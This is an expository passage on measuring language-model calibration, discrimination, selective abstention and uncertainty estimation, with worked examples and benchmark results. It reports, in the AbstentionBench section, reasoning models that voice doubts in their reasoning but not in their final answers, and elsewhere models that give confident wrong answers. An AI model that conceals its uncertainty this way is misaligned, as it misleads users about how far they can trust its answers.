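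Stated confidence poses a further problem because models use so few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on knowledge questions, mathematics problems and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Because most confidences fall on a few round numbers, ECE depends heavily on where the bins begin and end. For the same set of GPT-5.2 answers and confidences on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, and 0.102 with twenty equal-width bins. The last figure, taken from the paper's table, is 24% higher than the first, although the paper's text puts the change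 at about 13%.

The choice of bins matters less for some data. When *Beyond the Final Layer* recomputed its results for LLaMA-3 with 10 to 25 bins, the ECE for languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. An ECE is more credible when it is reported with such a check and the number of questions used to compute it.

### Better ways to estimate the gap

If a model uses only twenty or so values, the simplest remedy is to treat each value as its own group, as in the examples of A, B and C. Values that the model rarely uses will still have too few answers. For continuous scores, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method called ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The data then determine the number of bins, so the researcher can't choose a number that makes the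 model look better calibrated.

Smoothed ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, has no bins at all. An answer with a confidence of 71% counts fully at 71%, a little less at 70% and 72%, and hardly at all at 40%. The formula is

$$\text{smECE} = \int_0^1 \left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_i K_\sigma(t, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i) \right| dt$$

where $K_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped weight of width $\sigma$ around each confidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains two details that make it work. The bell curve folds back at 0 and 1, so that no weight falls outside the scale. The width is also not a free choice, since a search finds the value of $\sigma$ that equals the resulting error. For A, B and C, smoothed ECE gives 0, 0 and 0.25 again.

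The same smoothing can replace the separate points of a reliability diagram with a curve. In *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), a statistics paper on a different problem, the curve mostly agreed with the binned diagram. Such a curve still doesn't show resolution. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found it much harder to compare two recalibration methods on smoothed plots than on diagrams that also show sharpness, which is close to what Murphy called resolution.

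*V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a function that predicts accuracy from confidence. For the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, the estimate is unbiased as long as the function correctly indicates whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level of confidence, even if its accuracy predictions are off. The direction of the gap is much easier to learn than its size.

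### Counting what a mistake costs

All of these estimates still give A a perfect score. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, make this one of their main objections to ECE. They imagine a task on which a model is right half the time, and compare a constant confidence of 50% with an estimator that gives 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one. The constant has an ECE of 0 and the other estimator 0.25, even though a user who accepted only answers above 50% would, with the second estimator, accept every right answer and no wrong ones. Smoothed ECE also ranks the useless constant first. Another objection is that neither measure depends on the stakes. If the user needs 90% confidence before acting, the second estimator never reaches that threshold, but its ECE stays at 0.25.

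Their alternative is a measure called EURO, short for expected utility renormalized by the oracle. It assumes that the user either trusts an answer or rejects it. Let $G$ be what the user gains by trusting a right answer instead of rejecting it, and $L$ what the user saves by rejecting a wrong one instead of trusting it. Trusting an answer with confidence $p$ pays if $pG > (1-p)L$, which is the same as

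$$p > u, \quad \text{where } u = \frac{L}{G+L}$$

The number $u$ thus serves both as the level of risk and as the confidence a user should demand. EURO adds up what the user achieves by following this rule and divides it by what an oracle, who always knows which answers are right, would achieve:

$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right, trusted}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

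Suppose trusting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, so that $u = 0.8$. A's 70% is below this threshold, so the user rejects everything and EURO is $24/38 = 0.63$. With B, the user trusts the 60 answers at 90% and rejects the rest, which gives $30/38 = 0.79$. With C, the user trusts everything, including the 30 wrong answers, which gives $14/38 = 0.37$. If instead rejecting a right answer is four times as bad as trusting a wrong one, then $u = 0.2$ and every answer from every model clears the threshold. B's extra information then doesn't change the user's decisions, and all three models score 0.90.

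Subramani and colleagues compare estimators over all levels of risk by taking the area under the curve of EURO against $u$. On APIGen, a benchmark in which models call software tools, a constant estimate had a smoothed ECE of 0.001 and an area of 0.777. One of their estimators, which predicts correctness from the model's internal activations, had a smoothed ECE of 0.05 and an area of 0.873, so the constant was better on smoothed ECE, where lower is better, but worse on area. The difference in area looks modest partly because an area of zero means that the estimator misleads the user every time, so even an uninformative constant scores well above zero.

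Subramani and colleagues also fault the Brier score for leaving out the level of risk. Any single Brier score does leave it out, but the score is closely related to EURO. If a trusted wrong answer costs $u$ and a rejected right answer costs $1-u$, the Brier score is exactly twice the average cost per question over all values of $u$ from 0 to 1. The area under the EURO curve averages the same costs with different weights. The curve itself is more useful than its area, because somebody who knows the stakes can read off the value at that level of risk.

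### Recalibration

A consistently overconfident model can often be corrected without retraining. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. Sampling uses the same operation to pick tokens, but temperature scaling uses it only to adjust the confidence in the top candidate.

The developer runs the model on questions with known answers that were not in its training data. An optimiser then finds the value of $T$ that gives the correct answers the highest total log probability, and the developer keeps this $T$ for new questions. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence. Dividing every score by $T$ does not change their order, so the top candidate and the model's accuracy stay the same.

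Guo and colleagues found this one number surprisingly effective. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, it reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while most of the more flexible methods they tried did worse. These were 2017 classifiers, so the figures don't indicate how well the method would work on current language models. The method also needs raw scores, so for stated confidence a developer can instead use a lookup table that replaces each number with the accuracy observed at that number. On Dai and Wang's questions, a stated confidence of 100 from Gemini 3.1 Pro would become 79.

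Recalibration would turn C into A. If the questions have two possible answers, a temperature of about 3.5 lowers C's confidence from 95% to 70%. ECE falls from 0.25 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.2725 to 0.21, but every answer still has the same confidence, so the reader cannot tell which are more likely to be right. The experiments with ACUTE show a milder form of this problem. On APIGen, two standard recalibration methods reduced the average smoothed ECE of six models from 0.22 to 0.02 by moving the confidences into a narrow range near the models' overall accuracy. Both methods had a smaller area under the EURO curve than the estimators that used activations.

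The correction has to come from labelled data because a model's confidence doesn't show how far it is from the model's accuracy. C's 95% would look the same if 95 in 100 of its answers were right, but the correct temperature would then be 1. The labelled questions must also resemble the ones the model will face, and Guo and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution. Suppose C is given harder questions and gets only 40 in 100 right, but its confidence stays at 95%. The old temperature still lowers this to 70%, which is 30 points too high. An image classifier in a factory may process similar pictures every week, but nobody can draw up a representative sample of everything people will ask a chatbot. Even on the original questions, one temperature can't correct both overconfidence about law and underconfidence about arithmetic, which raises the issue of calibration within groups.

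### What counts as correct

Measuring calibration also requires deciding which answers are correct. This is easy for a birthday but harder for a summary, because quality is a matter of degree. Subramani and colleagues had models summarise scientific papers in one sentence. They scored each summary's wording against a reference summary using ROUGE-L and counted scores of at least 0.3 as correct. About 22% of the summaries passed, but about 60% would have passed at a cut-off of 0.2 and about 6% at 0.4. For the open model Gemma 3 12B, the smoothed ECE of the token-probability confidence was 0.39, 0.19 and 0.04 at cut-offs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, although the summaries and confidences were the same each time. The probability of a whole sentence is tiny because it is the product of many token probabilities, so it looks well calibrated when nearly every summary counts as wrong.

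Sampling creates another ambiguity, since a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it gives the right birthday on 60 runs out of 100, 60% is a good estimate of its chance of being right on the next run. But a reader who already has one of the answers wants to know whether that date is right, so the wrong dates should get lower confidence than the right one. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) treats expected accuracy on a question and the correctness of a particular answer as different targets, and estimates the first from 100 sampled answers per question.

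Longer answers are rarely right or wrong as a whole. Suppose a model writes that Astrid Lindgren was born in Vimmerby in 1907 and published the first Pippi Longstocking book in 1954. The place and the year of birth are correct, but the book came out in 1945. To mark the whole answer wrong would ignore what it gets right, and to give it two thirds of a point would not warn the reader about the date. The alternative is to split the answer into claims, mark each one as true or false and attach a confidence to each. Calibration then has the same definition as before, with claims in place of answers:

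$$P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{confidence in the claim} = p) = p$$

ECE, the Brier score and Murphy's decomposition carry over in the same way, with $n$ as the number of claims. A calibrated model might give 95% for Vimmerby, 90% for 1907 and 40% for 1954, and the reader would know which one to look up. A single figure for the whole text is much less helpful. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%.

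The calibration score depends on how the answer is divided into claims. If a model states ten claims with 90% confidence and only five are true, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40. If it adds 90 trivial claims at 100%, such as that Lindgren was a person, and all of them are true, ECE drops to 0.04, though the ten claims that matter are as badly calibrated as before. Omissions don't affect the score, so the claims in an answer about a drug can be well calibrated even if the answer leaves out the drug's most dangerous side effect.

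Claims in the same answer tend to fail together. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, career and date of death all wrong. A thousand claims from fifty biographies can therefore provide much weaker evidence about calibration than a thousand separate questions, and an analysis that treats the claims as independent will overstate the certainty of the result.

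## Telling right answers from wrong ones, and declining to answer

The imaginary models A, B and C all get 70 of 100 questions right. A gives every answer 70% confidence, and C gives every answer 95%. B gives 90% to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. B's confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. A reader with time to check only 40 of the answers can use B's confidence to choose which ones, but can't use A's or C's because they are the same for every answer.

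The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

B's 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones make 2,100 pairs. In 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 40%. In 16 × 6 = 96 the reverse is true, and the remaining 708 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUROC is (1,296 + 354)/2,100 = 0.79. With A and C every pair is a tie, which gives 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A score of 1 would mean every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one.

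The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a term from radar. The curve shows what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong ones lie above each possible threshold. At a threshold of 50%, B keeps 77% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The area under the curve equals the chance defined above.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If B reported 99% and 80% in place of 90% and 40%, its expected calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.21, but its AUROC would still be 0.79, because every comparison between two answers would come out the same. Recalibration could then bring the numbers back to 90% and 40%, again without changing the AUROC. For the same reason, recalibrating C makes it identical to A but leaves its AUROC at 0.5.

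This holds for any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidence levels, but the common methods don't always preserve it. A lookup table can reverse the order. The model that gets 40 of 50 right at 60% confidence and 30 of 50 right at 80% has an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than chance. After the table swaps the two confidence levels, the AUROC is 0.62. Temperature scaling can also change the order when questions have more than two candidate answers, because the same temperature affects a top answer with one strong rival differently from a top answer with many weak ones.

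A good AUROC can come from the mix of questions. A model might give 96% confidence on each of fifty questions about capitals and get 48 right, and 40% on each of fifty questions about acronyms and get 20 right. It would be perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all hundred questions would be 0.82. But somebody who asks only about acronyms would see 40% every time, and the AUROC on those questions would be 0.5.

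### Selective prediction

Software can also use the confidence to decide whether the reader sees an answer at all. In selective prediction, the system answers if the confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, for instance by saying that it doesn't know. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

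With a threshold of 50%, B answers 60 questions and gets 6 wrong. Its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 10%, down from 30% when it answers everything. A and C can't lower their risk, because with any threshold they answer either every question or none. Declining at random wouldn't help either, since a random 60 of A's answers would still include about 18 wrong ones.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. For A and C, the curve is flat at 30%. B's curve stays at 10% up to a coverage of 60%, then climbs to 30% as less certain answers are included. A perfect confidence score would keep the risk at zero up to a coverage of 70%, the share of questions that the model gets right. A clinic that tolerates an error rate of at most 5% can't use B on these questions, since no threshold brings its risk below 10%.

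### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. The rule that Subramani and colleagues use for trusting an answer then carries over, with a gain of 1 and a loss of λ. A model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer only if its expected score, $p - \lambda(1-p)$, is above zero, which means

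$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Applied to 100 questions, the rule gives these scores:

| λ | Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 36 | −20 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 0 | −200 |

At λ = 3, B answers its 60 confident questions and scores 54 − 3 × 6 = 36. A's 70% confidence is below the threshold, so it abstains throughout and scores 0. C is exactly as accurate as A, but its 95% confidence is above the threshold, so it answers everything and scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20. Recalibration would raise C's score to 0, but reaching 36 would require better discrimination.

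Most exams and benchmarks are marked as in the first row, where a guess never scores worse than declining to answer. In the other rows, the best policy depends on λ, which the model can't work out from the question alone. "What does PGGB stand for?" may come from a curious reader or from somebody about to sign a contract with the company. A developer can set λ for a product with one purpose, but a general chatbot needs the user to say what is at stake, or else has to make an assumption about it.

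### A guarantee without calibration

The threshold rule goes wrong if the confidences are wrong. Split conformal prediction is a method that gives a guarantee even then. With multiple-choice questions and a target error of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers that the developer did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
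3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 15%.

The remaining options include the correct one with a probability of at least 90%. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The correct option is removed only if its score exceeds the 90th smallest of the others, which would put it in the top ten places and has at most a 10% chance of happening. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated or make no sense, but a poor model leaves three or four options where a good one leaves one.

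For an open question, which has no list of options, the method can work on the claims in an answer. A person first checks every claim in 99 answers. Each answer's score is the highest confidence the model gave to any false claim in it, or zero if all its claims are true. The 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off, and the software deletes every claim with confidence at or below the cut-off from a new answer. The probability that no false claim remains is at least 90%.

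In the example about Astrid Lindgren, the model gave 95% to her birthplace, 90% to her year of birth and 40% to a wrong publication date. A cut-off of 60% would remove only the wrong date, while one of 92% would also remove the correct year of birth. If a model gives every claim the same confidence, false claims in ten of the 99 answers are enough to delete everything it writes. The guarantee still holds, but only because an empty answer contains no false claims. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists a related method, conformal abstention, among approaches that reduce hallucination by having the model decline to answer.

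The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the 100 cases would not change how likely any result is. If the calibration cases are exam questions and the new ones come from patients, the 90% no longer applies. The 90% is also an average over all the cases. If four in five questions are about capitals and the rest are about acronyms, a method that succeeds on every capital and half the acronyms reaches 90%, but a person who asks about the acronym PGGB has a 50% chance of success. The average is also taken over possible calibration samples. With a particular set of 99 cases, the long-run success rate is typically within about three points of 90%.

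Selection can also undo the guarantee for a reader who acts only when a single option remains. Suppose 40 of 100 questions leave a single option, and that option is wrong for 10 of them, while the other 60 questions all keep the right option among several. The overall error rate is 10%, as guaranteed, but this reader is wrong on 25% of the questions they act on.

### Questions that have no right answer

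Using a confidence threshold assumes that the model could give a right answer. Some questions have no definite right answer as asked, such as this one from Kirichenko and colleagues' paper: "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned.

AbstentionBench contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern events after the model's training. Others are matters of opinion, leave out necessary facts, or don't make clear what the user wants. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They counted a response as an abstention if it didn't answer directly, even if it gave a partial answer or only pointed out the uncertainty. A small language model,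 Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses and matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

The study tested twenty models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made hardly any difference. On average, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

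Training for reasoning made models worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. They abstained less even in mathematics, where they were better at the questions that did have answers. Giving one of them more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, but their answers do not indicate this.

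These two reasoning models are open models from early 2025, and the results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed, so the 24% should not be applied to the models of late 2026. In the benchmark's tests, adding a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) that described when to abstain led both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain more often, without many more needless abstentions.

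*PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on multiple-choice questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One question is where Solomon Mikhoels was assassinated (Minsk). Every question also offers "I don't know" and "No correct option". In 1,849 of the 18,486 questions, the true answer is not listed, so "No correct option" is the right choice. The models chose it in 0% to 43% of those questions.

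A model's accuracy on ordinary questions was a poor guide to how it handled trap questions, which had no correct option. GigaChat 3.1 and YandexGPT 5 Lite both got 47% of the ordinary questions right, but recognised 5% and 35% of the traps respectively. Ministral 3 14B had the second-highest accuracy, 52%, and the best calibration, with an average confidence of 55%, but it picked a false answer on 96% of the traps. Chetvergov and colleagues measured calibration only on questions that had a correct option, and a model can be well calibrated on those but still rarely reject a list with no correct answer.

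Qwen2.5-14B's trap score, the highest of any model, overstates how well it recognizes traps. It chose "No correct option" on 43% of them, but no model chose that option more than about 20 points more often on traps than on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-14B must therefore have chosen it on at least 23% of the ordinary questions, where a correct answer was listed. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B chose "I don't know" on 98% of the traps and about as often on other questions, so its accuracy was 6.6%, below the 8.6% expected from random choice. Its average confidence was 98%, but most of its answers were "I don't know", which the scoring counted as wrong. Its calibration error of 0.91 is therefore a poor measure of how well it judges its own knowledge.

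All 18 models were fairly small, and they had to choose without reasoning first, in most cases with a single token. The results don't show how a large model would choose if it could reason about the options first.

### How often current models decline

The most recent figures for the large commercial models come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 specialist questions in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The models answer from memory, without web access. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a question about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The prompt tells the model to be clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong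 answer".

The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the case λ = 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The prompt doesn't mention this threshold, and a model that follows the instruction strictly and declines to answer when it is 60% sure lowers its expected score.

A second measure, the hallucination rate, is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part:

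$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

The hallucination rate is how often a model answers wrongly, instead of declining, when it doesn't give the right answer. Model A answers everything and is right 70% of the time, so 30% of its answers are wrong, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines. Model B with a threshold of 50% has a hallucination rate of 6/46, or 13%.

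The table shows how five models' responses divide, in rounded percentages calculated from the published figures. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of all answers that were fully right or wrong.

| Model | Version of test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | 58 |
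| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 7 |

The figures for the first two models are from Jackson and colleagues, who place Haiku among the more reliable models. Its hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's, but an answer from Haiku is no safer to trust, since more than half of the answers from either model are wrong. Haiku declined far more questions and was less accurate on the rest.

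Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026 but only the third-best score, 20. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, an Italian commentary, gives the model's hallucination rate as 86%, which is consistent with the other two numbers. On the first version of the test, the best score rose from 4.8 at the test's launch in November 2025 to 33 in April 2026. By September it had reached 44, which Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-6 Astra. These scores don't support Money.it's conclusion that frontier models are not improving and are only becoming more confident when they are wrong.

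Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, but while it got about nine more questions in a hundred right than Carbon, it also got about seventeen more wrong.

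Which of the two is better depends on λ. Based on the shares in the table, Fable scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than roughly half the credit for a right one. At λ = 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 2. That comparison is a little unfair to Fable, which might decline more often if the prompt included the three-point penalty for wrong answers.

### The cost of declining

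A model can get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on the first version of AA-Omniscience, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's main score has a similar weakness. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

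Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its general ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on the test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would therefore earn a third of the test's credit, the same as one that answered every question and got half of them right.

Declining does harm when the model would have been right. With a threshold of 50%, B declines 40 questions, 16 of which it would have got right. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) scores this with two numbers. Precision is the share of abstentions that prevented a wrong answer, which for B is 24 of 40, or 60%. Recall is the share of would-be wrong answers that the model withheld, which is 24 of 30, or 80%. Both depend on what the model would have answered, so the test also has to collect answers to the questions it declines.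 Published hallucination rates don't include this information.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models about people, places and other entities. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a matching description for 38.8% of the entities, but Llama declined about 31% and was wrong on 30%, while Gemma declined under 3% and was wrong on 59%. Declining seems to have reduced Llama's wrong answers without reducing its right ones. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many of those they could have answered correctly.

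Gemini 4 Argon, the more cautious of Google's two Gemini 4 models on AA-Omniscience, may better illustrate how declining to answer can reduce the number of right answers. It had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, 4%, but was not among the top three by score. With so few wrong answers, it could miss the top three only if it got fewer than half of the questions right, at least ten percentage points below Carbon. The figures don't show whether Argon had less knowledge or declined more readily.

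An abstention is more useful if it directs users to an answer, and *KGHaluBench* recommends that models do this when they decline. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit systems that pass hard questions to other tools, such as a web search. Search reduces errors but leaves many of them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, which tests models in conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 gave incorrect information in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On research questions, search cut the share of references that did not hold up from 39% to 7%, and the share of claims that the cited source did not support from 84% to 30%. Even with search, then, claims often cited real sources that did not support them.

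## Methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty

Software that declines to answer when confidence is below a threshold needs a confidence score for every answer. Most scoring methods rely on signs that the model could easily have given a different answer. A model's answers can vary because it lacks the information needed to answer, but also because the question allows more than one good reply.

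Epistemic uncertainty comes from information the model lacks. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai because it lacked the correct date, and a web search could have removed the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself and remains however much information the model has. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name a sport. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) also counts differences in wording as aleatoric, since a model can phrase the same fact in several equally correct ways.

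A method that measures disagreement can confuse ambiguity in a question with a lack of knowledge. Suppose a model answers "Which team won the championship?" ten times, naming the Boston Celtics four times, the Kansas City Chiefs three times and the Los Angeles Dodgers three times. All three are right, for basketball, American football and baseball. A 4-3-3 split among three invented birthdays would get the same score, but the model should ask which sport the user means in the first case and say it doesn't know in the second. The method can also miss ambiguity. If the model always assumes basketball, it names the Celtics ten times and the score shows no uncertainty, even if the user meant baseball and got the wrong answer.

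Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how well uncertainty estimates work when a question has several right answers or is unclear. They prepared 539 questions in three versions. The first has a single right answer, the second accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third leaves out so much that the only right response is to ask for clarification. They applied 16 methods to five models, including GPT-4.1, and measured how much the results improved as they discarded the least confident answers. A score of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is the best possible order. Stated confidence scored an average of 0.61 on questions with a single right answer and 0.26 on questions with several. All 16 methods did worse when a question had several right answers, and also when unclear questions were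 mixed with clear ones.

The first drop occurs because equally good answers split the probability between them. If there are N such answers, even a model that knows them all can give each one only 1/N. When "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" are both correct, for example, each gets 50%, which looks like doubt. Unclear questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification but picked one reading and answered it, so their scores showed less uncertainty than on wrong answers to clear questions. The study included no reasoning models, but AbstentionBench found those even less ready to decline unanswerable questions.

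One way to tell ambiguity from missing knowledge is to clarify the question and see whether the answers still disagree. Adding "in basketball" should change all ten answers to the Celtics, but adding that Adam Kalai is a computer scientist doesn't supply his birthday. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used clarification to test its method, which labels the source of uncertainty from ten answers. Clarification reduced uncertainty most where the label was ambiguity and least where it was missing knowledge. *From Answers to Interpretations* proposes estimating ambiguity from the different ways of reading the question, without generating answers. This takes less compute, and the estimate no longer depends on the model's knowledge of each sport.

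### What each method needs

Most methods produce a single score without attempting this separation. They differ in how much access to the model they need and how much computation they add.

| Method | Access to the model | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | Token probabilities | None |
| Probability of "True" | Token probabilities | One more prompt, plus sampled alternatives in some versions |
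| Agreement among samples | Text only | About ten more answers and a comparison of their meanings |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, or token probabilities for the full version | About ten more answers and a comparison of their meanings |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens or one more prompt |
| Probe on activations | Internal activations | Almost none, after training on questions with known answers |

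### Token-probability confidence

The confidence score that takes the least computation is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This score falls as answers get longer, even if the model is equally sure of every token. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9, but an answer of ten such tokens scores 0.35. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of adding them. When the average is converted back to a probability, both answers score 0.9. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that length normalisation has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

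Averaging can also hide a low probability on the token that matters. Suppose a sentence about Astrid Lindgren has ten tokens. Nine have a probability of 0.99, and the tenth, the year of her birth, has 0.3. The normalised score is 0.88, even though the year is probably a guess.

The other problem is that the score applies to a single wording, even when other wordings mean the same thing. A model asked for the capital of France might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" 0.15. Together, these correct answers have a probability of 0.95, but the highest-scoring one gets only 0.5.

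### The probability of "True"

A model can also assess an answer it has already written. The prompt shows the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is (a) True or (b) False. The software then reads the probability that the model gives to "a" as the next token. This avoids the paraphrase problem because the verdict has only two possible forms, however many ways the answer could be written.

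In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the model first samples several answers, and the prompt lists them all, followed by the one to judge. The prompt also contains up to 20 examples from other questions, each with the correct verdict. These examples make the method more accurate, but someone has to supply the verdicts, and long questions leave room for fewer examples. The same model writes the answer and judges it, so an error in its training text can affect both the answer and the judgment.

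### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

A program can turn repeated sampling into a score by asking the model the same question ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary, and calculating the share that agree with the answer being scored. It can compare dates or names letter by letter, but it has to compare whole sentences by meaning.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely the meanings spread. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

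1. Sample ten answers at a temperature of 1. Separately, generate one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which counts as the model's actual answer.
2. Group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes this judgement (in the study, GPT-3.5).
3. Find the probability $P(c)$ of each group $c$ and calculate the entropy:

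$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

The full version computes $P(c)$ by summing the probabilities of the answers in the group. The discrete version, which needs only text, uses the share of samples in the group.

One of the paper's examples is the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a mutated protein, KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes wrote "G12D". Suppose seven of ten samples name G12C, two name G12D and one names an unrelated protein. The discrete version gives

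$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten samples had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different meaning. An entropy over wordings would also be 2.30 if all ten sentences were worded differently, so it would not reflect the agreement among the seven.

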